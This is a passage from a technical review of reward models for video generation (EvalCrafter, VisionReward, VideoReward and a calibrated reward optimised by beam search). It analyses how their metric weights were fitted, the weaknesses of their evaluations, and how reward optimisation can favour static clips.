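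Liu and colleagues ran five generators on 512 prompts, which gave about 2,500 clips. One generator always added a watermark, so they put it on every clip. Raters first had to complete 100 trial tasks with more than 90% accuracy. Seven people then scored clips from 1 to 5 on each of the four aspects and on how much they liked the clip overall. Liu and colleagues kept the 1,024 "most objective and professional" of the 8,647 scores but gave no rule for choosing them. If they dropped raters who disagreed with the majority, the remaining scores are easier to predict than those of ordinary viewers.

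They then fitted a separate linear regression for each aspect. Write $y_i$ for the human score of clip $i$ and $m_{ij}$ for its value on metric $j$. Least squares picks the weights $b_j$ and the constant $b_0$ that minimise

$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-b_0-\sum_j b_j m_{ij}\Big)^2$$

The weights can have either sign. If raters mark down clips that score high on a metric, its weight can come out negative.

Liu and colleagues fitted the weights on 80% of the samples, "from four different methods", and tested them on the other 20%. People had rated five generators, so the fifth may have served as the test set, which would be a hard check, or the split may have been random. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores.

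| Aspect | Strongest single metric | Plain average | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 0.536 (technical score) | 0.549 | 0.554 |
| Match with the prompt | 0.289 (number of objects) | 0.319 | 0.323 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.690 (warping error) | 0.544 | 0.567 |
| Motion quality | −0.433 (average flow) | −0.382 | 0.450 |

For the first three aspects, fitting raised the correlation by at most 0.023. With about 200 test ratings, differences this small could easily be due to chance. On temporal consistency, the fitted score did worse than one of the metrics it combines, possibly because warping error varies so widely, from an average of 0.0006 for PikaLab to 0.0413 for Floor33. A few very large errors can dominate a linear fit, whereas a rank correlation depends only on the order of the values.

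Motion quality is the one large improvement, and nearly all of it comes from a change of sign. Average flow alone correlated at −0.433 with the ratings, so counting it backwards would already have reached 0.433. The resulting leaderboard ranks generators almost exactly by how little their clips move:

| Generator | Average flow | Fitted motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| Gen2 | 0.70 | 56.43 |
| PikaLab | 0.50 | 55.77 |
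| Show-1 | 2.07 | 53.74 |
| ZeroScope | 4.50 | 53.61 |
| VideoCrafter1 | 5.44 | 53.08 |
| Hotshot-XL | 5.06 | 52.98 |
| ModelScope | 6.99 | 52.47 |
| Floor33 | 9.26 | 49.16 |

The Spearman correlation between the two columns is −0.95. The raters may well have been right about these clips, since they were judging whether the motion was correct and the generators of 2023 often distorted whatever they moved. Gen2 and PikaLab also had the best technical image quality of the five rated generators, so the regression can't separate a preference for small movements from a preference for those two generators. However, Liu and colleagues report that viewers mostly preferred slight movement. They designed the score to compare finished generators. As a training reward, it would probably push a generator towards stills.

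Liu and colleagues also describe no fitting for the step that combines the four fitted aspect scores into a total. Yet their raters had said how much they liked each clip overall, and those answers suggest that the aspects don't count equally. Gen2 came first for overall liking even though its clips matched the prompts relatively poorly.

### VisionReward: a weighted count of yeses

Xu and colleagues fit weights across all aspects at once. They divided video quality into nine dimensions, such as alignment with the prompt, stability, physics and preservation (whether objects keep their shape), and broke these down into 64 yes-or-no questions. Most of the questions belong to sets that run from a strict standard to a lenient one. The four alignment questions ask whether the video meets all of the prompt's requirements, most of them, some of them, or at least doesn't fail completely, so a perfect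 match gets four yeses and a complete failure gets none.

Each step on the alignment scale has its own weight, so some steps can count for more than others. In the fitted reward, avoiding complete failure adds 1.142 and going from "most" to "all" adds 0.954, while the two steps between them add only 0.252 combined. A single weight on a five-point alignment score would have made all the steps equal.

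Annotators answered the questions for 33,000 videos, of which 30,000 came from three generators and the rest were real footage. They agreed on 89% of the answers. Xu and colleagues selected 89,473 of the roughly two million answers, with about as many yeses as noes for each question. They used these to fine-tune a vision-language model, CogVLM2-Video, to answer the questions for new clips. The fine-tuned model still makes many mistakes, with test accuracy of 64.8% for stability, 68.1% for physics, 72.0% for preservation and 75.4% for the amount of movement. GPT-4o, without this training, did worse on all four.

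### The Bradley-Terry model

The weights come from a separate set of 1,795 pairs of clips for which people had chosen the one they preferred. To turn choices into weights, Xu and colleagues use the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each clip a score $r$ and assumes that the probability of a rater preferring clip A to clip B is

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

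The percentage depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

In VisionReward, a clip's score is the sum of the weights of the questions that got a yes. With $x_i=1$ for a yes and $x_i=0$ for a no, the gap is

$$r_A-r_B=\sum_i w_i\,(x_i^A-x_i^B)=\sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

Each $\Delta x_i$ is 1, 0 or −1, and a question with the same answer for both clips drops out. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences. With $p$ for the predicted probability that the rater chooses A, and $y=1$ if the rater did so and 0 otherwise, the program minimises

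$$-\sum_{\text{pairs}}\big[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\big]$$

It does this in small steps, changing each weight by $-\alpha(p-y)\Delta x_i$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

The example below compares two made-up clips on three of the real questions, using their published weights. Both clips have the same answers to the other 61 questions.

| Question | Weight | Clip A | Clip B | Difference |
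|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the video meet all the requirements in the prompt? | 0.954 | yes | no | +1 |
| Is the object's movement completely realistic? | 0.439 | no | yes | −1 |
| Is the image quality very stable? | 0.269 | no | yes | −1 |

Clip A scores 0.954 and clip B scores 0.439 + 0.269 = 0.708. The gap is 0.246, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is $1/(1+e^{-0.246})$, or 56%. If this pair is in the training data and the rater chose B, then with $\alpha=0.1$ each weight moves by 0.056 in B's favour, to 0.898, 0.495 and 0.325. The predicted probability for A falls to 52%.

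### Removing negative weights

Xu and colleagues worded the questions so that a yes should always be good, but plain regression still gave some of them negative weights. They attribute this to correlations among the answers. If two questions nearly always get the same answer, the data barely constrain how to divide the weight between them, so weights of 0.8 and −0.3 predict choices almost as well as 0.25 and 0.25. The difference is harmless when ranking existing clips, but a generator trained against the first pair of weights could raise its reward by failing the second question.

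To eliminate negative weights, the program resets them to zero after each pass through the data, and it repeats this until the weights stop changing. Xu and colleagues report that accuracy stays high.

VisionReward's published weights are zero for 35 of the 64 video questions. Alignment with the prompt accounts for 37% of the highest possible score. All four questions about how much the objects move have zero weight, and the four about camera movement together account for 2.6% of that score. The answers to each question about object movement correlated with people's preferences at between −0.08 and −0.01, so the raters were close to indifferent to how much objects moved.

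Given such ratings, EvalCrafter's regression could penalise movement. VisionReward can't do so directly because its weights can't be negative, but this constraint doesn't reward movement either. A clip with a motionless subject loses nothing on those four questions and is probably more likely to pass the ones about stability and preserved shapes.

### Accuracy against other rewards

Xu and colleagues compared pairwise accuracy on two sets of video pairs, excluding pairs that people had called a tie. Clips in GenAI-Bench last about two seconds, while those in their own set, MonetBench, last up to six.

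| Reward | GenAI-Bench | MonetBench |
|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 74.4% | 72.1% |
| VideoScore | 71.4% | 54.9% |
| PickScore (trained on still images) | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 (trained on still images) | 73.0% | 62.5% |
| Gemini as VLM judge | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o as VLM judge | 54.3% | 48.3% |

On the short clips, an image-only reward model does slightly better than VisionReward. On the longer clips, VisionReward leads by almost ten points, which Xu and colleagues attribute to its training on questions about movement and change. But the MonetBench clips came from the same three generators as VisionReward's training clips, which gives it an advantage. The comparison also doesn't show how much the weights help, because Xu and colleagues report no accuracy for an unweighted count of yes answers.

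Most of the effort goes into training a network to answer the questions. Once it can answer them, fitting the weights takes little data. In a version of VisionReward for still images, 200 pairs were enough for 77.6% accuracy, 4,000 pairs gave 81.3%, and 8,000 gave no further improvement.

### Pairs in which nothing gets worse

Xu and colleagues also used VisionReward to choose pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method VideoDPO uses to train on preferred and rejected clips. Normally the preferred clip is the one with the higher total. In the worked example that is clip A, although clip B has more realistic motion and a steadier picture. If many pairs are like this one, the generator learns to sacrifice realism and steadiness to follow the prompt.

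To prevent this, Xu and colleagues add up the weighted answers within each dimension $k$,

$$R_k(x)=\sum_{i\in k}w_i x_i$$

and keep a pair only if the preferred clip has $R_k(A)\ge R_k(B)$ in all nine dimensions, as well as a clearly higher total. The rule throws out the example pair. It also makes the balance between dimensions much less important, because a clip that is at least as good on every dimension can't lose under any set of non-negative weights on them. The price is that fewer pairs qualify. In one experiment, about 22,000 prompts with four clips each yielded roughly 9,400 pairs.

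To test the rule, they trained the generator CogVideoX-5B twice, on about 5,000 pairs each time. When they selected pairs by total score alone, 28% broke the rule, as Xu and colleagues (2026) report in the published version. These are the average scores that VisionReward then gave each generator's clips:

| Score | Before training | Pairs chosen by total | Pairs that satisfy the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
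| Alignment | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Amount of movement | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Physics | 0.344 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| Preservation | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Total | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Selecting by total score improved preservation but worsened alignment and reduced movement. With the rule, alignment improved, but the movement score still fell by 21%, compared with 36% without it. The rule prevents any single pair from rewarding a loss in any dimension, but it doesn't control everything else that changes during training.

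It also can't protect qualities that have zero weight. The questions about object movement have zero weight, so the movement score in the table can only reflect the camera. A clip with a frozen subject counts as no worse than one with a moving subject, and can enter the training data as the preferred clip. All the scores in the table come from the same reward that selected the pairs, so they don't show that viewers would prefer the new clips.

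Stricter rules did not help. The total reached 4.539 when Xu and colleagues required the preferred clip to be no worse on each of the 20 subdivisions of the dimensions, and 4.514 when they required it to be no worse on every question. To get 5,000 pairs under these rules, they had to accept smaller gaps in total score, which may explain the weaker results.

### VideoReward: learned scores instead of questions

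*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from EvalCrafter's) introduces VideoReward, a small vision-language model trained to score visual quality, motion quality and text alignment directly, without a fixed list of metrics or questions. The data set has 16,000 prompts, 108,000 clips from 12 generators and 182,000 annotated pairs. Three annotators judged each pair, choosing A, B or a tie separately for each quality, and a further reviewer settled disagreements. The motion quality guidelines asked for natural and stable movement, but also for clear movement rather than still scenes, which gave annotators an explicit reason to mark down static clips.

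The same annotators also scored single clips from 1 to 5, so Liu and colleagues could compare the two kinds of data that EvalCrafter and VisionReward had used. A network trained on the scores reached 70.2% accuracy on new pairs, and one trained on the choices between two clips with the Bradley-Terry model reached 72.6%. The gap was larger for motion quality, at 65.6% against 73.5%. Liu and colleagues explain that annotators can often see a difference between two clips they would score the same.

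The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for ties, so the final version of VideoReward uses an extension with a constant $\theta$ greater than 1:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+\theta e^{r_B}},\qquad P(B\succ A)=\frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+\theta e^{r_A}}$$

The remaining probability belongs to a tie. (The paper prints $\theta$ next to the wrong term in the first formula, so the probabilities don't add up to 1.) Liu and colleagues set $\theta=5$, so two clips with equal scores tie with a probability of two thirds, and A needs a lead of about 1.6 to have an even chance of winning outright. Training with ties hardly changed the accuracy on clear preferences, but it moved the scores of tied clips closer together. Otherwise, the reward would give a generator a strong signal from differences that people consider negligible.

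VideoReward also scores visual and motion quality from the video alone, and processes the prompt only afterwards, to score text alignment. In earlier designs, the same video could receive a different visual score when paired with a different prompt.

For the overall reward, Liu and colleagues put the three scores on a common scale and average them with equal weights. VideoReward thus learns to score each quality from human judgments, but its designers choose the weights, as EvalCrafter's do. Of the three systems, only VisionReward fits the weights to people's overall choices.

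Liu and colleagues tested several rewards on GenAI-Bench and on 26,500 pairs from newer generators, again without ties:

| Reward | GenAI-Bench | Newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.7% | 50.2% |
| VisionReward | 72.4% | 67.6% |
| VideoReward | 72.9% | 73.6% |

VideoScore, which learned from older clips, drops to chance on the newer ones, so a reward fitted to one generation of videos can become useless for the next. VideoReward's lead over VisionReward may also come from its training data, since half of the generators in that data were recent commercial ones. The table therefore doesn't establish whether learned scores are better than weighted questions. On GenAI-Bench, VideoReward's figure uses only its text-alignment score, because Liu and colleagues considered those clips too different in appearance and motion from its training data.

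Anyone can read VisionReward's weights and see that object movement has no effect on the score. VideoReward's scoring is spread over a network's parameters, so a developer has to test it on clips to find such gaps. Both required a great deal of paid annotation. Oshima and colleagues avoided that expense by fitting the weights of a few existing metrics to a VLM judge's scores.

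## Weights fitted to a model's ratings: the calibrated reward of Oshima and colleagues

Oshima and colleagues needed a reward that took little enough computation to use at every step of a search during generation. They had VLM judges rate a limited number of finished clips, fitted a weighted sum of less computationally demanding metrics to the ratings, and then used that sum as the reward. They treat the judges as oracles, meaning they take the ratings as correct, and add that human raters could replace them if the budget allowed.

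The calibrated reward is the usual weighted average, $r^*=\sum_i w_i r_i/\sum_i w_i$, over the six VBench metrics. All of these except text-video consistency score a video of a galloping horse the same whether the prompt asked for a gallop or a portrait. With one fixed set of weights, the reward can barely reflect how much motion a prompt calls for. To account for this, Oshima and colleagues fit different weights for different kinds of prompts.

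### How they fitted the weights

Three of the four prompt sets come from DEVIL, which grades prompts by the motion they call for. Within each grade, Oshima and colleagues picked one prompt at random for each type of subject, such as cats, trucks or nature. The fourth set is 30 random captions from MSRVTT, a widely used collection of captioned videos.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Clips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
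| DEVIL-high | 22 | 1,408 | A boat flips over on a big wave |
| DEVIL-medium | 22 | 1,408 | Sheep graze in Bolivia |
| DEVIL-static | 17 | 1,088 | A cat looks at the camera |
| MSRVTT | 30 | 1,920 | A man waters his plants |

Latte, a generator with 1.1 billion parameters, made 64 clips for each prompt. The sampler added no further noise, so a prompt's 64 clips differed only in their starting noise. Two VLM judges from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, scored the clips from 1 to 10.

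To find the weights, a program tried every combination in which each $w_i$ is 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. For each combination, it computed $r^*$ for the clips in a prompt set and correlated the results with one judge's scores. The combination with the highest Pearson correlation defined the reward for that prompt set and judge. With four prompt sets and two judges, this produced eight calibrated rewards.

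The grades are rough. DEVIL-medium contains both a quiet meadow of tulips and the start of a motorbike race, and DEVIL-static contains a convoy of trucks driving through water and up a road. A single weight on dynamic degree applies to every prompt in a set, including the misfiled ones.

### Which metrics followed the judge

Single metrics often correlated weakly with Gemini's scores, and which ones did best depended on the type of prompt. On high-motion prompts, dynamic degree correlated with the scores more strongly than the consistency metrics did. On medium and static prompts, subject consistency and motion smoothness mattered more. Aesthetic quality tended to correlate well when there was little motion and less well when there was a lot, which Oshima and colleagues attribute to motion blur and abrupt changes of composition. Text-video consistency was often among the best single metrics,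 although it can miss flaws in individual frames.

The fitted weights follow the same pattern, with dynamic degree weighted more heavily on DEVIL-high and less on DEVIL-medium and DEVIL-static. This reverses EvalCrafter's result, where human raters marked down movement. The judge's instruction to consider whether the amount of motion suits the prompt probably explains part of the difference. The shift in weights shows that the judge followed this instruction well enough for the effect to be measurable with optical flow, but it is weaker evidence of what viewers want when they aren't told to consider motion.

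Oshima and colleagues also fitted separate weights to GPT-4o's ratings, and the weight on dynamic degree again depended on how much motion the prompts called for. But the weights differed from those fitted to Gemini 1.5's ratings, so a reward calibrated to one judge is not necessarily calibrated to the other. The difference may arise because Gemini 1.5 accepts video files, while GPT-4o accepts still images and has to infer movement from a selection of frames. Deciding which set of weights is better would require people's ratings of the same clips.

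The project page of Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) illustrates what goes wrong with a single metric. For each prompt, a program kept the clip out of 64 that scored highest on that metric, and the researchers noted its faults:

| Prompt | Smoothness or subject consistency | Dynamic degree | Aesthetic or imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm sweeps an elephant into a river | Little motion | Poor match with prompt | Little motion |
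| Aerial view of a beach | Little motion | (no example) | Poor match with prompt |
| A black car under a blue sign | Little motion, poor match | Inconsistent, poor match | Poor match with prompt |
| A yellow-haired girl explains a game | Little motion | Inconsistent | Poor match with prompt |

The researchers, who chose the examples, say the clips picked using the calibrated reward show none of these faults. For the beach prompt, they also list no fault for the clip picked using text-video consistency alone.

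### Why metrics that conflict combine well

The negative correlation between dynamic degree and many of the other metrics looks like an obstacle to combining them, but it is the reason that combining helps. Take two metrics, $a$ and $b$, and standardise them, which means shifting and scaling each so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they correlate with the rater at $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ and with each other at $\rho_{ab}$, their sum correlates with the rater at

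$$\rho_{a+b}=\frac{\rho_a+\rho_b}{\sqrt{2+2\rho_{ab}}}$$

Suppose that each metric correlates at 0.3 with the rater and that the two metrics correlate at −0.4 with each other. Their sum correlates with the rater at $0.6/\sqrt{1.2}$, or 0.55. If the metrics were uncorrelated, this would be 0.42, and if they correlated at +0.4, it would be only 0.36.

The gain comes from the denominator. Suppose $a$ measures steadiness, $b$ measures motion, and the rater likes both. Much of the variation in each comes from clips having more of one and less of the other, and the rater is largely indifferent to that trade-off. These opposite differences cancel in the sum, leaving the variation the rater cares about, such as whether a clip has a lot of motion and is also steady.

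The same example shows how precise the weights need to be. Keep the weight on $a$ at 1 and lower the weight on $b$ in the steps that Oshima and colleagues used:

| Weight on $b$ | Correlation with the rater |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.30 |

Including the second metric matters a great deal, and so does choosing a weight in roughly the right range. Changing the weight from 1 to 0.75 does almost no harm.

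### The grid and least squares

Five possible values for each of six weights give $5^6=15{,}625$ combinations, or 15,624 without the all-zero one. Some are duplicates, because doubling all the weights changes neither $r^*$ nor the ranking of clips. Removing the duplicates leaves 14,833 mixtures, and a computer can test them all quickly once it has the metric values and the ratings.

There is also a direct solution. Pearson correlation doesn't change if a constant is added to the reward or if the reward is multiplied by a positive number. The mixture with the highest correlation is therefore the one that ordinary least squares would find, the method that EvalCrafter used. Write $S$ for the table of covariances among the six metrics and $q$ for the list of their covariances with the judge's scores. Then the best weights are proportional to

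$$w=S^{-1}q$$

which amounts to solving six equations with six unknowns. On the clips used for fitting, no weighted sum of these metrics correlates better with the judge. The grid can match this solution at best.

Unlike least squares, the grid allows no negative weights, and no metric it includes can have more than four times the weight of another. Excluding negative weights is sensible in a reward, as it was for VisionReward, but it is a drawback on static prompts, where a judge may dislike movement. Least squares could then count dynamic degree against a clip, while the grid can only give it zero weight, leaving the consistency metrics to penalise movement indirectly.

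The limit of four to one has no such justification. Least squares with non-negative weights would remove this limit and still take a fraction of a second. The coarse grid is probably harmless if the metrics vary by similar amounts from clip to clip, but Oshima and colleagues did not standardise the metrics.

### A weight does not show how much a metric matters

How far a metric moves the reward depends on its weight multiplied by its spread:

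$$\text{influence}_i=w_i\,\sigma_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of metric $i$ across the clips. Suppose that smoothness has a weight of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01, and dynamic degree a weight of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Their influences are 0.010 and 0.0125, so dynamic degree affects the ranking more with a quarter of the weight. With these spreads, the grid also contains no mixture in which smoothness has more influence than dynamic degree, except those that drop dynamic degree altogether. If the judge's ratings called for such a mixture, the search could not find it.

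Oshima and colleagues solve part of this problem by taking the logarithm of dynamic degree and dividing it by 16. Otherwise, raw flow would outweigh everything else in the reward. But values in a similar range can still vary by very different amounts. If the logarithm is natural, a clip with twice as much flow as another gains $\log(2)/16$, or 0.043. To gain as much on smoothness, a clip's interpolation error would need to fall by 11 of the 255 brightness levels, which is a large change for a metric that is usually close to its maximum.

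A fitted weight can mislead even when the metrics are standardised. In a variant of the two-metric example, $b$ has no correlation with the rater, while $a$ still correlates at 0.3 with the rater and −0.4 with $b$. The best mixture gives $b$ 40% of the weight of $a$ and raises the correlation with the rater from 0.30 to 0.33. It gives $b$ this weight because $b$ cancels a part of $a$ that is unrelated to the ratings. Someone who read the weights as the rater's preferences would wrongly conclude that the rater prefers videos that score high on $b$.

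Ranking the six metrics by their fitted weights is therefore unsafe. Comparing one metric's weight across prompt sets is safer if its spread and the other weights stay similar, so the larger weight on dynamic degree for high-motion prompts probably reflects a difference in the judge's scores. The separate correlations between each metric and the judge's scores support this interpretation.

The size of the reward also suggests how the metrics are weighted. Before any search, clips from the generator VideoCrafter2 have an average reward of 0.337 on DEVIL-high and 0.555 on MSRVTT. Smoothness and subject consistency usually exceed 0.9, while text-video consistency is usually below 0.3, so an average of 0.337 is possible only if most of the weight falls on metrics with low values. If text-video consistency averages 0.25 on these clips and the remaining metrics average 0.6, text-video consistency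 must have about three quarters of the weight on DEVIL-high. Its share would be smaller if dynamic degree is also low here. The two average rewards come from different formulas, so the higher one on MSRVTT doesn't mean that VideoCrafter2 makes better clips for that set's prompts.

### Fitting and testing on the same clips

In all four prompt sets, the calibrated reward correlated better with Gemini's ratings than any single metric did. On the clips used to choose the weights, it could not have done worse than the best single metric, because the grid includes the mixtures that give one metric all the weight. The important measure is the size of the gain on new clips, but Oshima and colleagues report no correlation on clips held back from the fitting.

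Oshima and colleagues also report that the calibrated reward's correlations are statistically significant, with $p<0.01$. With 1,088 clips, a correlation of about 0.08 would be significant at that level. The test also assumes that the clips are independent and that the weights were chosen without using them, and neither assumption holds.

Six weights can overfit even with over a thousand clips per set, because the clips come from only 17 prompts and clips for the same prompt resemble each other. If every clip were independent, fitting six metrics of pure noise to the static set's ratings by least squares would give an average $R^2$ (the squared correlation) of $6/1087$, or a correlation of about 0.07. But to the extent that the correlation rests on differences between prompts, the sample size is closer to 17. In the extreme case, the same six noise metrics would give an average $R^2$ of $6/16$,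 or a correlation of about 0.6. The grid would give a lower value because it has no negative weights. The real situation lies between these extremes, depending on how much of the variation in ratings is between prompts.

Leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard check, would need no further ratings. It fits the weights to all prompts but one, measures the correlation on the omitted prompt, and repeats this for every prompt. If the weights change greatly from round to round, the fit depends on which prompts were in the set.

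### Agreement within a prompt

When a program selects clips, it compares those made for the same prompt. Oshima and colleagues calculate one correlation over a whole prompt set, which also counts differences between prompts. Write $x$ for the reward, $y$ for the judge's score, and $\bar x_p$ and $\bar y_p$ for their averages over the 64 clips of prompt $p$. The covariance then splits into two parts:

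$$\text{Cov}(x,y)=\underbrace{\text{Cov}(\bar x_p,\bar y_p)}_{\text{between prompts}}+\underbrace{\text{average of }\text{Cov}_p(x,y)}_{\text{within prompts}}$$

Best-of-N benefits only from the within-prompt part of the correlation. Suppose that half of the variation in both reward and ratings lies between prompts. A reward that correlates with the judge at 0.8 between prompts and not at all within them has an overall correlation of 0.4, but it is useless for choosing a clip. A reward with those two values swapped has the same overall correlation and is excellent for choosing a clip.

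Scores are likely to differ greatly between prompts. A small generator such as Latte will render a parked car better than an elephant swept into a river, so the judge's average score should be higher for the car. Text-video consistency also depends on a prompt's wording, since ViCLIP gives some captions a higher similarity than others even when the clips match equally well. If the easier prompts also have favourable wording, text-video consistency gains weight for a reason unrelated to picking the better clip.

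The cost of a mistake here is easy to estimate. If rewards and ratings follow bell curves, keeping the best of $N$ clips by reward raises the judge's score by about

$$\rho_{\text{within}}\;\sigma_{\text{within}}\;m_N$$

where $\sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores within a prompt and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard bell curve, about 2.3 for $N=64$. With a standard deviation of one point, a within-prompt correlation of 0.55 gives a gain of 1.3 points out of 10, a correlation of 0.3 gives 0.7 points, and a correlation of zero gives nothing. The overall correlation doesn't appear in the formula.

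Oshima and colleagues do not report a within-prompt correlation and did not choose the weights to maximise it. With 64 clips for each prompt, they could have subtracted each prompt's average from the metrics and the ratings and then run the same search. The within-prompt agreement is probably positive, because when they later used the calibrated rewards to guide generation, the judges' own scores for the resulting clips rose. That would be hard to explain if the rewards agreed with the judges only between prompts. Weights chosen for within-prompt agreement might still have been different and better.

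### Using the weights on other prompts

Oshima and colleagues write that each grade of motion requires its own mixture of metrics. They also ran a test that bears on this claim, applying weights from two of the DEVIL sets to the MSRVTT prompts. Clips made with the DEVIL-medium weights scored 2.54, and clips made with weights fitted to MSRVTT itself scored 2.53. The DEVIL-high weights also improved the scores.

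A difference of 0.01 over 30 prompts is too small to be meaningful, so the weights fitted on the other prompt set worked as well on MSRVTT as those fitted on MSRVTT itself. This partly answers the objection about fitting and testing on the same prompts, because weights chosen without any MSRVTT ratings still helped there. It also weakens the claim that each kind of prompt needs its own weights, since separate fitting brought no measurable benefit, at least for these two sets. Quite different weights can select clips of nearly the same quality, as the flat top of the two-metric example shows, which may explain the result.

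However, both sets consist mostly of everyday scenes with some movement, such as people at work, animals and traffic. The claim is most plausible at the extremes, where the weights on dynamic degree should differ most. A better test would apply the static weights to the exploding and collapsing scenes of DEVIL-high, and the high-motion weights to a scene such as a cat looking at the camera. If the results were still equal, a developer could use one set of weights for everything. If they were much worse, the developer would need to sort each new prompt by motion before choosing the weights, and sorting errors would affect the reward.

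For the more capable Wan 2.1, Oshima and colleagues fitted the reward weights on clips from the 1.3-billion-parameter version and used them to guide the 14-billion-parameter version. This saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that the two versions make similar mistakes. If only the larger version can animate a running dog without distorting it, the best balance between motion and consistency may differ between the two.

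They reused the same weights for longer clips, going from 33 frames to 81. Dynamic degree depends on the logarithm of the flow summed over all frames. With the same amount of movement per frame, an 81-frame clip has 2.5 times the total flow, which adds a constant 0.057 to every clip's dynamic degree and leaves the ranking unchanged. The effect on subject consistency is less predictable, because that metric compares every frame with the first, and a subject has more time to turn or leave the picture in a longer clip.

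### What the fit saves

Oshima and colleagues justify the fitted reward by the number of judge queries it saves. Fitting takes 64 queries per prompt, one for each clip. Consulting the judge directly during the search would take 1,600, or 25 times as many, because the search has 32 candidates at each of 50 denoising steps.

The paper's times for this comparison are inconsistent. At 15 seconds per query, 64 queries take 16 minutes and 1,600 take 24,000 seconds, or 6 hours and 40 minutes. The paper gives 102,400 seconds for the direct search, more than 28 hours. That is 1,600 times 64, so the calculation may have used the number of clips instead of the seconds per query. The 25-to-1 ratio of queries doesn't depend on this figure.

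A developer can also reduce the number of queries without fitting a reward. *Free2Guide* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2025) uses GPT-4o directly to guide generation. GPT-4o receives four key frames of a clip and rates how well they match the prompt on a scale from 1 to 9. According to Oshima and colleagues, the method searches only during the first 5 to 10 denoising steps. In a 50-step run, that avoids at least 80% of the queries. But four frames show little about motion, and Oshima and colleagues got substantially higher rewards when they searched at every step.

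The comparison of 64 with 1,600 queries omits the most obvious alternative, which is to keep the clip the judge rated highest among the 64 already generated for a prompt. This takes the same 64 queries and uses the judge's actual ratings instead of an approximation. For a prompt used in the fitting, the calibrated reward is worth having only if the search it makes possible finds better clips than the best of those 64.

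The method saves many more judge queries when the weights carry over to new prompts. Oshima and colleagues needed 1,408 ratings from a judge to fit the reward for DEVIL-medium, fewer than a direct search would use for a single prompt. After that, new prompts require no judge queries. The case for the method's efficiency therefore depends less on the comparison of query counts than on the transfer test, which covered only 30 prompts from one collection.

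## What happened when the calibrated reward was optimised

A reward's scores may match a judge's ratings of finished clips but stop matching them once a program searches for clips that score well. Oshima and colleagues optimised their reward with diffusion latent beam search, which steers a generator while it is still making the clip. They then checked the results in several ways, some of which provide much stronger evidence than others.

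### How the search works

The search keeps $B$ half-finished videos, called beams, and continues each of them in $K$ different ways at every denoising step. The beams start as pure noise. Each step then has four parts:

1. For each beam $z_t$, the network predicts the noise, which gives a one-step guess $\hat z_0$ at the clean latent.
2. The program moves the beam one step towards that guess and adds a little fresh noise. It does this $K$ times, with different noise $\epsilon^{(i)}$ each time:

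$$z_{t-1}^{(i)}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+\sigma_t\,\epsilon^{(i)}$$

3. It estimates the finished clip from each of the $KB$ candidates, decodes the estimate into frames and computes the calibrated reward.
4. It keeps the $B$ candidates with the highest reward, whichever beams they came from, and discards the rest.

After the last step, the program returns the best of the remaining clips. With two beams and four continuations each, it scores eight candidates per step.

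Because the one-step guess is unreliable early on, the search can use a lookahead. From each candidate, the program runs about six fast denoising steps to the end, scores the resulting preview, and discards it. Six steps gave nearly all of the benefit, and 20 gave no further gain. Eight candidates with lookahead did at least as well as 32 without it. For 16 or 32 candidates, Oshima and colleagues got the best results when $K$ was about 25–50% of the total, which means two to four beams.

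### How far the reward rose

The table shows the average reward for CogVideoX-5B on 22 prompts that call for extreme motion, such as a chariot race. A network evaluation is one run of the denoising network.

| Method | Candidates | Network evaluations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | 50 | 0.429 |
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 3,200 | 0.474 |
| Best-of-128 | 128 | 6,400 | 0.478 |
| Beam search | 16 | 1,200 | 0.481 |
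| Beam search | 32 | 2,400 | 0.490 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 8 | 2,500 | 0.497 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 16 | 4,900 | 0.517 |

On the smaller Wan 2.1, best-of-256 raised the reward from 0.313 to 0.360 using 12,800 evaluations, and the search with lookahead raised it to 0.393 using 5,000.

Counting network evaluations leaves out decoding and scoring, which take most of the computing time according to the paper. Best-of-128 decodes 128 clips, while a search with 16 candidates decodes 16 at each of about 50 steps, or roughly 800 in total. Oshima and colleagues still report that the search also does better at equal running time. In *LatSearch*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid decoding during the search by training a reward model to score the noisy latents directly.

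The best-of-N results also show how unusual the searched clips are. If the rewards for one prompt follow a bell curve, the best of 64 clips is on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 128 is 2.59 above it. The gain of 0.045 for best-of-64 therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.019. This predicts 0.479 for best-of-128, and the measured value was 0.478. With that standard deviation, the search's 0.517 is about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. Best-of-N would need hundreds of thousands of clips to reach that reward, if the bell curve holds that far out.

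When Oshima and colleagues fitted the weights, the judge rated 64 clips per prompt, so hardly any of the rated clips had rewards this extreme. For these prompts, the clips also came from a different generator, Wan 2.1. The search thus relies on the reward in a region where nobody had compared it with the judge's ratings.

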